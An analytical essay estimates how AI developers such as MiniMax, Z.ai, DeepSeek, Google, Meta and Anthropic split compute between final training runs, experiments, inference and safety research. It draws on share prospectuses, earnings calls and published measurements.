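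Some uses of compute are hard to classify. MiniMax runs training and inference on a shared system that moves computing resources between them. It also uses its own models as agents to help write software, which is inference but does not directly serve a customer. The two cloud lines do not show how much compute those agents use. They also do not separate a final training run from the experiments before it, since both count as training.

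Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes the GLM series of language models. Epoch AI uses the company's prospectus to put its spending in the first half of 2025 at $183 million for R&D compute and $9 million for inference, which makes R&D 95% of the total. GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）* gives 1.15 billion yuan for computing service fees within R&D in the same period, or about $160 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Exchange rates can't plausibly explain the difference, but R&D's share is still about 95% with the lower figure.

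GF Securities reports that more than 80% of Z.ai's revenue comes from local deployment, in which customers run the models on their own systems. Much of the inference on Z.ai's models therefore happens on chips that someone else pays for, so such a high share doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai has few customers. Two developers with equally popular models could report very different splits just because one sells access to its models and the other installs them on customers' systems.

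### Final runs at the two companies

The prospectuses don't list the cost of final training runs separately, so Denain and Wu estimated it and divided it by each company's disclosed R&D compute spending. Most of the models are public, which makes their training compute easier to estimate than OpenAI's. They drew 50,000 random combinations of utilization, rental price and, where necessary, FLOP. Each draw applied the same utilization and price to every model, because they assumed both mostly reflect market conditions. Errors therefore don't cancel out across models as they would if each model had its own draw.

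By Denain and Wu's median estimates, final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The median estimate of its final run's cost is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them in the total.

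Denain and Wu give MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 as $141 million, but that is the prospectus's figure for the calendar year 2024. Spending over the months they name was about $180 million ($37.5 million in the last quarter of 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025). They probably still calculated their percentage from the correct total, because removing Hailuo lowers it by 10.4 percentage points, and 10.4% of $180 million is close to Hailuo 02's $18 million. If they did use $141 million, the correct share is about 18%.

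The $216 million given for Z.ai also looks like a calendar-year figure. According to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), Z.ai's R&D expenses grew 44.9% in 2025 to 3.18 billion yuan, so they were about 2.19 billion in 2024. If compute made up 72% of that, as it did in the first half of 2025 by GF Securities' figures, it cost about $219 million in 2024. Z.ai's spending was growing, so the total for the later period that Denain and Wu describe should be higher. The disclosed total also leaves out chips that Z.ai owned. Correcting for either could only lower the final runs' share.

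None of this changes the main result, which is that three companies with very different budgets all seem to have spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the final runs of released models. Even at the top of Hailuo 02's range, with the other models at their medians, MiniMax's final runs would cost about $74 million, or 41% of $180 million. The remaining weakness is that the method prices the runs at assumed market rates but compares them with what the companies actually paid. For a developer with an unusually cheap contract, it would overstate the share spent on final runs.

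### Do followers need fewer experiments?

OpenAI works at the frontier, where researchers must run experiments to find out which of their many ideas work at scale. A company further behind can learn the answers from papers and rumors, study how a rival's model behaves, or train on its outputs (distillation). Even knowing that something is possible can help. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs.

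MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's even though its budget is less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation or of training on AI-written text from the web. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it is weaker still because MiniMax's share could be about the same as Z.ai's without the Hailuo video models.

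Data from more companies would help, but I doubt that this ratio can settle the question. Copying can reduce the compute needed for the final run as well as for the experiments. If distillation halves both, the follower saves half of its R&D compute but the share stays the same. A follower might also use the compute it saves for new experiments. A better test would compare the total R&D compute a leader and a follower each needed to reach the same performance. The prospectuses provide at least rough figures for the followers. For the leaders, the comparison would require R&D spending by model or by quarter, which OpenAI's accounts do not include.

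### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published an unusually exact cost for a final run. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could do the work in 57 days.

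The $5.6 million figure helped cause a sell-off in AI shares because it was so much lower than what American developers had spent, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. But it covers only the final run and, according to the technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 cost about 900 times as much, but a fairer comparison is with the final run of GPT-4o, which DeepSeek considered comparable to V3 in performance. On the estimate above, that run cost $22 million to $112 million, or 4 to 20 times as much as V3's.

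Post-training V3 took only 5,000 GPU-hours, under 0.2% of the total, partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into it from a model in its R1 series. V3's total does not include the compute used to develop that model.

DeepSeek has not published its total R&D compute, so outsiders cannot calculate V3's share. For illustration, if V3 were its only final training run, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost about $25 million at MiniMax's final-run share of 22.6%, or $58 million at OpenAI's 9.6%.

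DeepSeek later disclosed how much hardware it used for inference. Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, it served V3 and R1 on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, according to the English version of its statement in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). That is 43,536 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, serving users for about 64 days would take as many GPU-hours as V3's entire final run, which used 2,788,000. The inference figure covers every request from the website, the app and outside developers, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, but it comes from a single day that DeepSeek chose.

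In the same statement, DeepSeek says it uses all the machines for inference when demand is high, then moves some to research and training at night. A count taken at the busiest hour would therefore have found no research on them. If the peak of 278 machines was the whole shared pool, an average of 51, or 18%, were free for other work. That is about 9,800 GPU-hours a day, enough to repeat V3's final run in a little over nine months.

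## Google, Meta and SpaceX: AI labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which build the most capable models at Google and Meta, have no separate compute bill that outsiders can see. They share chips with search, advertising and recommendation systems. Google also rents chips to other companies, including rival AI developers, through its cloud business. An outsider therefore has to estimate how much of the parent company's compute the lab uses before estimating how the lab divides it. For OpenAI and MiniMax, outsiders could start from the company's total bill, because both companies use nearly all of their compute to develop and serve AI models.

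Google and Meta researchers did publish splits for their whole fleets in 2022, in papers about the environmental effects of AI.

### Google's three sampled weeks

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured how much of Google's energy went to machine learning. Most of them worked at Google, and they wanted to correct what they considered wildly inflated estimates of the carbon emitted by training. They calculated the figures retroactively, using data from one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021.

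They first counted the energy used by every GPU and TPU (Google's own AI chip) in the company's data centers, including the attached servers, networking and cooling. On these chips, they could tell training jobs from inference jobs. They then added the energy used for inference on ordinary processors (CPUs). Google's profiling system showed how much CPU time went to the software libraries that run inference, and power sensors on the servers let them convert that time to energy. They left out training on CPUs because Google did no significant training on CPUs alone.

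Machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in each of the three weeks. About three-fifths of that went to inference and two-fifths to training. The split covers research, development and testing as well as live products. Later slides by Patterson (2023) restated the result as shares of Google's total energy use, with training under 6% and inference under 9%.

The known errors mostly inflate the estimate for inference. Some of the libraries also served programs unrelated to machine learning, and the method may have counted some CPUs twice. Training's true share was therefore probably a little above two-fifths. It might have been higher still if measured in FLOP, because CPUs use much more energy per operation than AI chips do. Machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of all FLOP at Google but 10% to 15% of the energy.

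Very little of the training energy went to any one large model. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, so the sampled shares imply roughly 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours a year for training. Training GLaM, a 2021 Google language model with seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, took 456 megawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of that annual training total. Even then, the training share gave little indication of the energy used for Google's largest language models.

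### Meta's 10:20:70

*Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, says the power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure was split roughly into 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. This is weaker evidence than Google's because the ratio appears in a figure caption, without a date or a measurement method, and describes capacity rather than energy used.

In the experimentation phase, researchers tried many ideas, mostly in small jobs. Half of the training experiments on Meta's research cluster took no more than 1.5 GPU-days, and 99% took no more than 24 GPU-days. Promising models then moved to the training phase, where engineers trained them on larger and more recent data from Meta's products. They retrained the models behind Meta's search service every hour and the translation models every week. In the inference phase, models made trillions of predictions a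 day.

Much of the 20% of capacity used for training went to keeping existing products up to date, which is closer to running a service than to developing a new model, so the combined 30% for experimentation and training overstates R&D's share. The ratio also leaves out data processing, which took 31% of the energy for one recommendation model, compared with 29% for experimentation and training together and 40% for inference.

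Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with the 70% figure for inference. Wu and colleagues examined five recommendation models and one translation model, which together accounted for most of Meta's inference computing. Training and inference each caused about half of the recommendation models' carbon emissions, while inference caused 65% of the translation model's. The difference may arise because a company has to build enough inference capacity for its busiest hours, which leaves some of it idle at other times. Inference would then account for a larger share of capacity than of energy use.

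The ratio was probably changing quickly, too. Meta's training capacity had grown 2.9-fold in 18 months (about 2.0-fold a year), and its inference capacity had grown 2.5-fold, apparently over three years (about 1.4-fold a year). If those rates had continued, and experimentation had grown as fast as training, a 30:70 split would have become 39:61 within a year.

Neither study is a good guide to how these companies divide their compute in 2026. Google's last sample came more than a year before ChatGPT, and Meta's fleet mainly ran recommendation models. Both companies have since spent heavily on large language models, and neither seems to have published a comparable split. The Google study is still evidence that the company could separate training from inference across its whole fleet, even for past years. Google could presumably do so again, but it would now need rules for counting rollouts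 and research agents.

### What Alphabet and Meta tell investors

Alphabet, Google's parent company, tells investors what share of its machine-learning compute goes to its Cloud business. That share was about half in 2025, and in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said she expected "just over half" in 2026. She also said Alphabet's capital spending was for DeepMind's frontier models, Google's consumer services and advertising, cloud customers, and smaller ventures, but she did not give the share for any use other than cloud.

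The Cloud half includes the inference Google runs when it sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main series of models. It also includes chips that Google rents to outside developers such as Anthropic, which may use them to train competing models. A chip counted as Cloud could therefore be used for training or inference, and for Google's own lab or a rival.

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, an analyst asked chief executive Sundar Pichai how he divided scarce capacity among projects. Pichai said the company starts with the R&D compute DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He added that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. His answer suggests that DeepMind's research has priority for compute, but he did not say how much it gets.

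The allocation can also change during the year. At an investor conference in March, Ashkenazi said that Google mostly uses TPUs internally and moves capacity where it is needed (transcript in Alphabet, 2026). The company may reallocate if demand exceeds expectations.

Cloud revenue has grown quickly since the February forecast. It rose 63% from a year earlier in the first quarter and 82% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), then more than doubled in the third (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls*). Cloud may now use well over half of the compute, but revenue is poor evidence for that because it also depends on prices and on services that need few AI chips. Google also planned to start booking revenue later in the year from TPUs that customers install in their own data centers.

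Alphabet's larger disclosures are even harder to connect to a lab. Its third-quarter filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), but that total covers the whole group.

Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But that spending pays for chips that rank posts and choose ads as well as chips for its frontier lab. On the October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, ten times as compute-efficient within a year, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (东方财富网, 2026). If he succeeds and people use Muse five times as much, it will need half as much compute. A fall in Muse's share of compute could then look like a retreat from AI products even though people were using Muse more.

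### How much the labs themselves use

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each use roughly half of their parent company's compute, but said it was unclear whether they use even that much. Epoch counted a lab's research, its training and all inference on its frontier models, including inference that other parts of the company manage.

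Whether DeepMind and its models account for more than half of Google's compute depends on two unpublished quantities, which are the compute Cloud uses to run Gemini for businesses and the compute used by search, advertising and other internal systems. Suppose Cloud gets 50 of every 100 units. If Cloud uses 10 of them for Gemini, and the other internal systems take 20 of the remaining 50, DeepMind and its models account for 10 + 30 = 40 units. If the amounts are swapped, the total is 20 + 40 = 60. With this even split, DeepMind's share is above half only if Gemini inference within Cloud exceeds Google's other internal uses. Epoch AI guesses that the other internal uses are larger.

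Outside analysts estimated that frontier AI and recommendation systems each used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Zuckerberg then made frontier AI a much higher priority, promising the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute." Meta also began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which makes its total compute harder to estimate as well. The boundary between the two uses is also unclear. The systems that choose what people see on Instagram are large transformers, the same kind of model behind ChatGPT, so work on one can contribute to the other.

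In September, Epoch AI published capacity estimates for OpenAI and four other developers. Its ranges are widest for the two labs that share computing hardware with a parent company.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
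| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |

DeepMind's capacity could have been well below OpenAI's or considerably above it. These figures combine R&D with inference, so any estimate of DeepMind's R&D compute is even less certain. If R&D took between half and two-thirds of DeepMind's capacity, as at OpenAI, it could have used anywhere from 0.5 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. However, there is no good evidence that DeepMind splits its compute as OpenAI does.

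### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, built its Colossus data centers in Memphis to develop its own models, but it now rents some of the capacity to competitors, including Anthropic and Google. An estimate that assigns all of Colossus to SpaceX's own lab would therefore overstate that lab's compute and omit some of Anthropic's.

SpaceX disclosed terms of its contract with Anthropic when it prepared to sell shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus states that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, but payments during the notice period would total only about $3.75 billion. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, noticed that SpaceX had not filed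 the agreement itself as a material contract and asked what consideration it had given to doing so.

SpaceX's disclosure is unusually good evidence of what a developer pays for compute, because the company receives the money and made the disclosure in a document with legal consequences. At the full monthly rate, SpaceX would have received more than a third of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026.

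The prospectus states the payment, but the number of chips it covers is much less certain because it has to come from outside estimates of the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, all of which Anthropic is renting, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic is also renting an unspecified part of Colossus 2. If it got only Colossus 1, it would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. At the August 2025 contract price of $1.30, the same money would rent 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the two sites held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

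Other suppliers' filings differ in whether they name Anthropic. TeraWulf, a data-center company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic will lease. It wrote only "a customer" in its filing, although its press release named Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Google and Amazon, which have the two largest arrangements with Anthropic, include them in their filings only within broader totals. Adding up only the contracts in which suppliers name Anthropic would therefore miss much of its capacity.

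Even a complete set of supplier contracts would not show how a developer divides its compute between training, inference and research. Anthropic would pay SpaceX the same monthly amount whether it used Colossus to train its next model, run agents for its own researchers or answer customers' questions, and it could switch between these uses without changing anything in the prospectus. SpaceX may be able to observe something about the jobs on its chips, but its investors mainly need to know whether Anthropic will keep paying.

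## Anthropic's share prospectus: how much compute serves paying customers

SpaceX's filing shows part of what Anthropic pays for compute, and Anthropic's accounts give some indication of what it uses compute for. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the registration statement an American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added results for July through September.

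No other American company devoted mainly to frontier AI had published a share prospectus. SpaceX went public in June, but its AI lab is one part of a larger business. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

### The total bill

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The bill was growing quickly within each year as well:

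| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Spending quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which Gan notes is a doubling every six months. The jump in the third quarter of 2026 partly reflects higher prices, so the number of chips probably grew more slowly than spending. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that about $5 billion of that quarter's bill was for short-term compute, which cost well above the rates in Anthropic's long-term contracts.

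Anthropic calls the ratio in the last column "compute efficiency," according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The ratio is revenue divided by the cost of all compute, including research compute, so it does not show the cost of serving customers. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $5 billion of compute costs has a ratio of 2 whether one-fifth or four-fifths of that compute serves customers. The company could also raise the ratio by cutting research.

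### Where each use appears in the accounts

The compute total shows what Anthropic bought. To see what the compute was used for, readers need costs broken down by function, as in most American technology companies' income statements. In that format, a developer's compute costs would be spread over several lines.

| Use of compute | Usual accounting line |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers | Cost of revenue |
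| Inference for free users | Cost of revenue, or sales and marketing |
| Training, experiments and evaluation, including safety research | Research and development |
| Agents that researchers and engineers use | Research and development |
| Agents that sales, legal or finance staff use | Sales and marketing, or general and administrative |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. Classifying the cost of serving free users takes judgment, because a company can treat it as a cost of running the service or of attracting people who may later pay. Internal inference has no separate line in the accounts. Its cost is assigned to the department that uses it, so R&D includes both the training run and the inference used by an agent writing training code.

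As at MiniMax, which expense line Anthropic records compute under affects its gross profit (revenue minus cost of revenue) but not its operating result. Its operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 would have been the same however it divided the compute bill between expense lines.

### Deriving the ceiling

From the filing's financial statements, Gan calculates that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Gan does not name the accounting lines behind these figures, but cost of revenue would give a ceiling of this kind. Let C be total compute spending, R the cost of revenue, and c the compute that served paying customers. Cost of revenue normally includes c along with other things, such as support staff and payment fees, so c cannot be larger than R. It follows that

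c ÷ C ≤ R ÷ C

and that all other uses together took at least 1 − R ÷ C. With a ceiling of 27%, paying customers accounted for at most $2.4 billion of the $8.945 billion, and at least $6.5 billion (73%) went elsewhere. If $400 million of the $2.4 billion had actually paid for staff and fees, the customers' share would have been 22% and the remainder 78%. The reasoning fails only if Anthropic records some of the compute for paying customers under another heading.

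The ceiling fell by 11 percentage points, but the share may not have fallen, since a share of 25% in both periods would fit under both ceilings. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue, of which at most 15 cents was for serving paying customers. At least 40 cents therefore went on compute for other users or purposes.

There is no published ceiling for the third quarter, and the short-term compute could have changed the customers' share substantially. If customers took 27% of the other $4.86 billion, their share of the whole bill would have ranged from 13%, with all the short-term compute going to research, to 64%, with all of it going to customers. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that a figure for the first half of 2026 may already be out of date.

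### What the other 73% contains

The 73% includes compute for free users and for everything Anthropic's staff do with its models, as Gan acknowledges, so it is larger than Anthropic's R&D share. If free users took 10% of all compute and staff outside R&D another 5%, R&D would have 58%. The filing does not give the share for either group.

Internal use is the more important unknown for anyone tracking how much AI research is done by AI. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop," or having AI build better AI, as the company's core business plan. If the plan works, agents should use a growing share of the research compute. The 73% would not change if those agents replaced human-run experiments. If it rose, the accounts would not show whether agents, free users or a large training run had caused the increase.

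Some of this spending may also be for unused capacity. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it pays for chips whether or not it has work for them. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing does not disclose how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much Anthropic is using. Few chips are probably idle, since Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, but that could change as new data centers open.

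The ceiling also covers only compute that Anthropic pays for. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft bring in more than two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, but the filing does not break down what Anthropic pays each of these companies, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. If a cloud company runs Claude on its own chips and takes its payment out of the sales revenue, those chips do not appear in Anthropic's compute bill. Paying customers would then account for a larger share of all the compute devoted to Anthropic's models than of the compute Anthropic pays for.

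Anthropic is changing how it obtains chips, which will make later years harder to compare with earlier ones. It has mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreading the cost over time as it would for equipment it owned. Under US accounting rules, part of the cost of such a lease can count as interest. If Anthropic leaves that interest out of its compute total, the total will shrink and the upper limit on customers' share will rise, even if the chips do the same work as before.

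### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Before the filing, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute split from figures in The Information. Anthropic had reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models and earned a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies a cost of revenue of $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of that cost as inference. That puts R&D at $4.1 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or about 60%.

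Epoch AI's 60% share for R&D is slightly below Gan's minimum of 62% for everything except paying customers, and the two figures cannot both be exactly right. If R&D alone took 60%, free users and internal use should push the combined share higher, but Epoch AI's 40% share for inference is above Gan's maximum of 38% for paying customers.

Epoch AI's total was most likely too small. Its $2.7 billion for inference would be 38% of $7.1 billion. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, so it would have had to spend about $2.7 billion in the last quarter to reach that total. This is plausible because it spent $2.05 billion in the quarter before and $3.39 billion in the quarter after. The $300 million missing from Epoch AI's total could be compute for free users or staff, which its method would have included in the $2.9 billion of salaries and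 other costs. R&D's share would then be 58%.

Epoch AI called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because they came from optimistic projections reported second-hand. The accounts match them fairly well, which is some reason to trust the similar estimates for OpenAI. However, an outsider can learn as little about free users from a 40% margin as from the accounts.

### One pool of chips

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic says it plans and assesses this compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload."

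Pooling makes commercial sense because chips that serve customers by day can train models at night, as DeepSeek's did. But with pooled chips, even an exact dollar share depends on how the company divides its bill. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, half on long-term contracts at $2 an hour and half on short-term contracts at $4, and customers use half of the chips. The hourly bill is $300. If the company assigns the cheaper chips to customers, their share is $100, or 33%. If it assigns them the expensive ones, which it may have rented because of a surge in customer demand, their share is 67%. Charging every use the average price gives 50%. The chips are used in the same way under all three methods, and if jobs move freely within the pool, there may be no fact about which contract a customer's request ran on.

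Anthropic's pool of compute is less uniform than the word "fungible" suggests. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building software to assign jobs across them. In the filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly. It may be expensive to serve customers from a cluster built for training.

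Although Anthropic plans its compute in total, it should still have some information about individual uses. Software that assigns jobs to chips has to keep track of them, and a company that bills customers by the token knows how much it generated for them. The purpose of a research job is harder to know. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

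### What the law requires and what auditors check

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair in all material respects under accounting rules. For compute, the auditor checks that the bills are real and that the company has recorded them in the right period and on the right lines of the accounts. Anthropic's annual accounts are audited, but its results for the first nine months of 2026 are not. The 38% ceiling for 2025 therefore has firmer support than the 27% for 2026, though people are more likely to quote the 2026 figure.

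The SEC reviews a registration statement and can ask for more information, but it does not vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." Liability is the main deterrent to false statements, since investors can sue over material errors in a registration statement, including errors in unaudited figures.

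Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Future compute bills clearly meet that standard. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments. SEC rules also require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic had not filed its compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those contracts would show prices and quantities, but probably not how Anthropic uses the chips.

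Strauss and O'Reilly also want the SEC to require developers to disclose how many tokens they process for customers, and the revenue and cost per token. They point to oil and gas producers, which already have to report their output, average prices and average production costs under common definitions. Multiplying the number of customer tokens by the compute cost per token would replace Gan's ceiling with an estimate. Token reporting would take some work to standardize, because a token from a large model costs far more to produce than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens differently. The remaining compute would still not be broken down.

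Securities law is even further from requiring a company to disclose what share of its compute goes to safety research. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, which includes safety research. If Anthropic had moved $200 million of compute from safety research to capabilities research in the first half of 2026, its R&D expense, gross profit and operating loss would have stayed the same. An auditor would have had no reason to look for the change and no accepted definition of safety research to test it against. Companies also have a reason to leave such a figure out of a prospectus, since a number that depends on disputed labels is easy to challenge in court and could expose them to liability.

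Anthropic's investors are arguably a special case. The company is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, under its charter, is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor who bought stock partly for that reason might well consider the share of compute used for safety important. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. But the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, so it can decide whether compute for safety is one of them.

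## Anthropic's one-week measurement of its research compute

Anthropic's accounts don't separate safety research from the rest of its R&D, but the company had estimated the safety share about five weeks before it published them. On September 17, 2026, it reported how it had used its research compute from July 13 to July 20. Safety work used about 6%. A second figure, 12%, is for AI-driven research, but news reports disagree about what it is a percentage of.

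The estimate came a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic published its methods and results so that other developers could take the same measurements. It included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore help enforce a slowdown. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two possible uses: reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

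Anthropic's point about verification is stronger for the amount of compute than for its purpose. Suppliers keep their own records of the chips and power they provide, which an outsider could compare with a developer's total. But Anthropic's own staff judged, on a best-effort basis, which jobs were safety research.

### What counts toward the 6%

The 6% is a share of AI R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic also defined safety work narrowly. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic did not count research that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic therefore calls its estimate conservative.

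Leaving out classifiers could greatly understate how much compute a developer uses for safety. In the hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, capabilities R&D takes 64% of a developer's compute, other R&D takes 4%, and safeguard classifiers take 4%. If all the other R&D is for safety, the safety share of R&D is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers would double safety's share of the developer's total compute, from 4% to 8%.

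Anthropic has not published the corresponding figure for its own classifiers, but it runs safeguards on a large scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Checking an action before it happens takes inference whether or not the monitor blocks it.

The compute used for research that serves both purposes is harder to estimate. If it took 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute, counting all of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 16%, and counting half would raise it to 11%.

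A strict rule makes sense if the figures will be used to limit capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield want the definition of such research to hold up even when companies reframe their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss research that speeds up AI development. A strict rule also makes Anthropic's 6% more credible as a minimum, since the company had an obvious interest in reporting a larger number, but it makes the figure a poor estimate of everything Anthropic does for safety.

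### Two readings of the 12%

EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute during the week, but IT之家 reports that the 12% was the share of AI-driven research devoted to safety.

If EconoTimes is right, 12 of every 100 units of R&D compute went to AI-driven research and 6 went to safety, with an unknown overlap between them. If IT之家 is right, the 12% does not reveal how much research AI drove, although the two percentages together set a limit. Let *a* be AI-driven research's share of R&D compute. Safety work inside it is then 0.12*a*, which cannot exceed the 6% that went to all safety work:

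0.12*a* ≤ 0.06, so *a* ≤ 50%

On that second reading, AI-driven research would also be more focused on safety than other research. If it took 20 of every 100 units of R&D compute, it would include 2.4 of the 6 units of safety work, or 12% of its own compute. The other 3.6 units would be 4.5% of the remaining 80. That would be mildly encouraging for anyone worried that automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

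EconoTimes's version is more likely because it fits the uses Anthropic discussed. A company considering a limit on the compute available to research agents would want to know how much those agents use now. The safety share within AI-driven research would help little with that decision.

Anthropic's measure of how much research is done by AI gives some idea of what "AI-driven" might mean. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories with varying degrees of detail. Claude, Anthropic's own model, investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. By August,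 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but none was fully autonomous.

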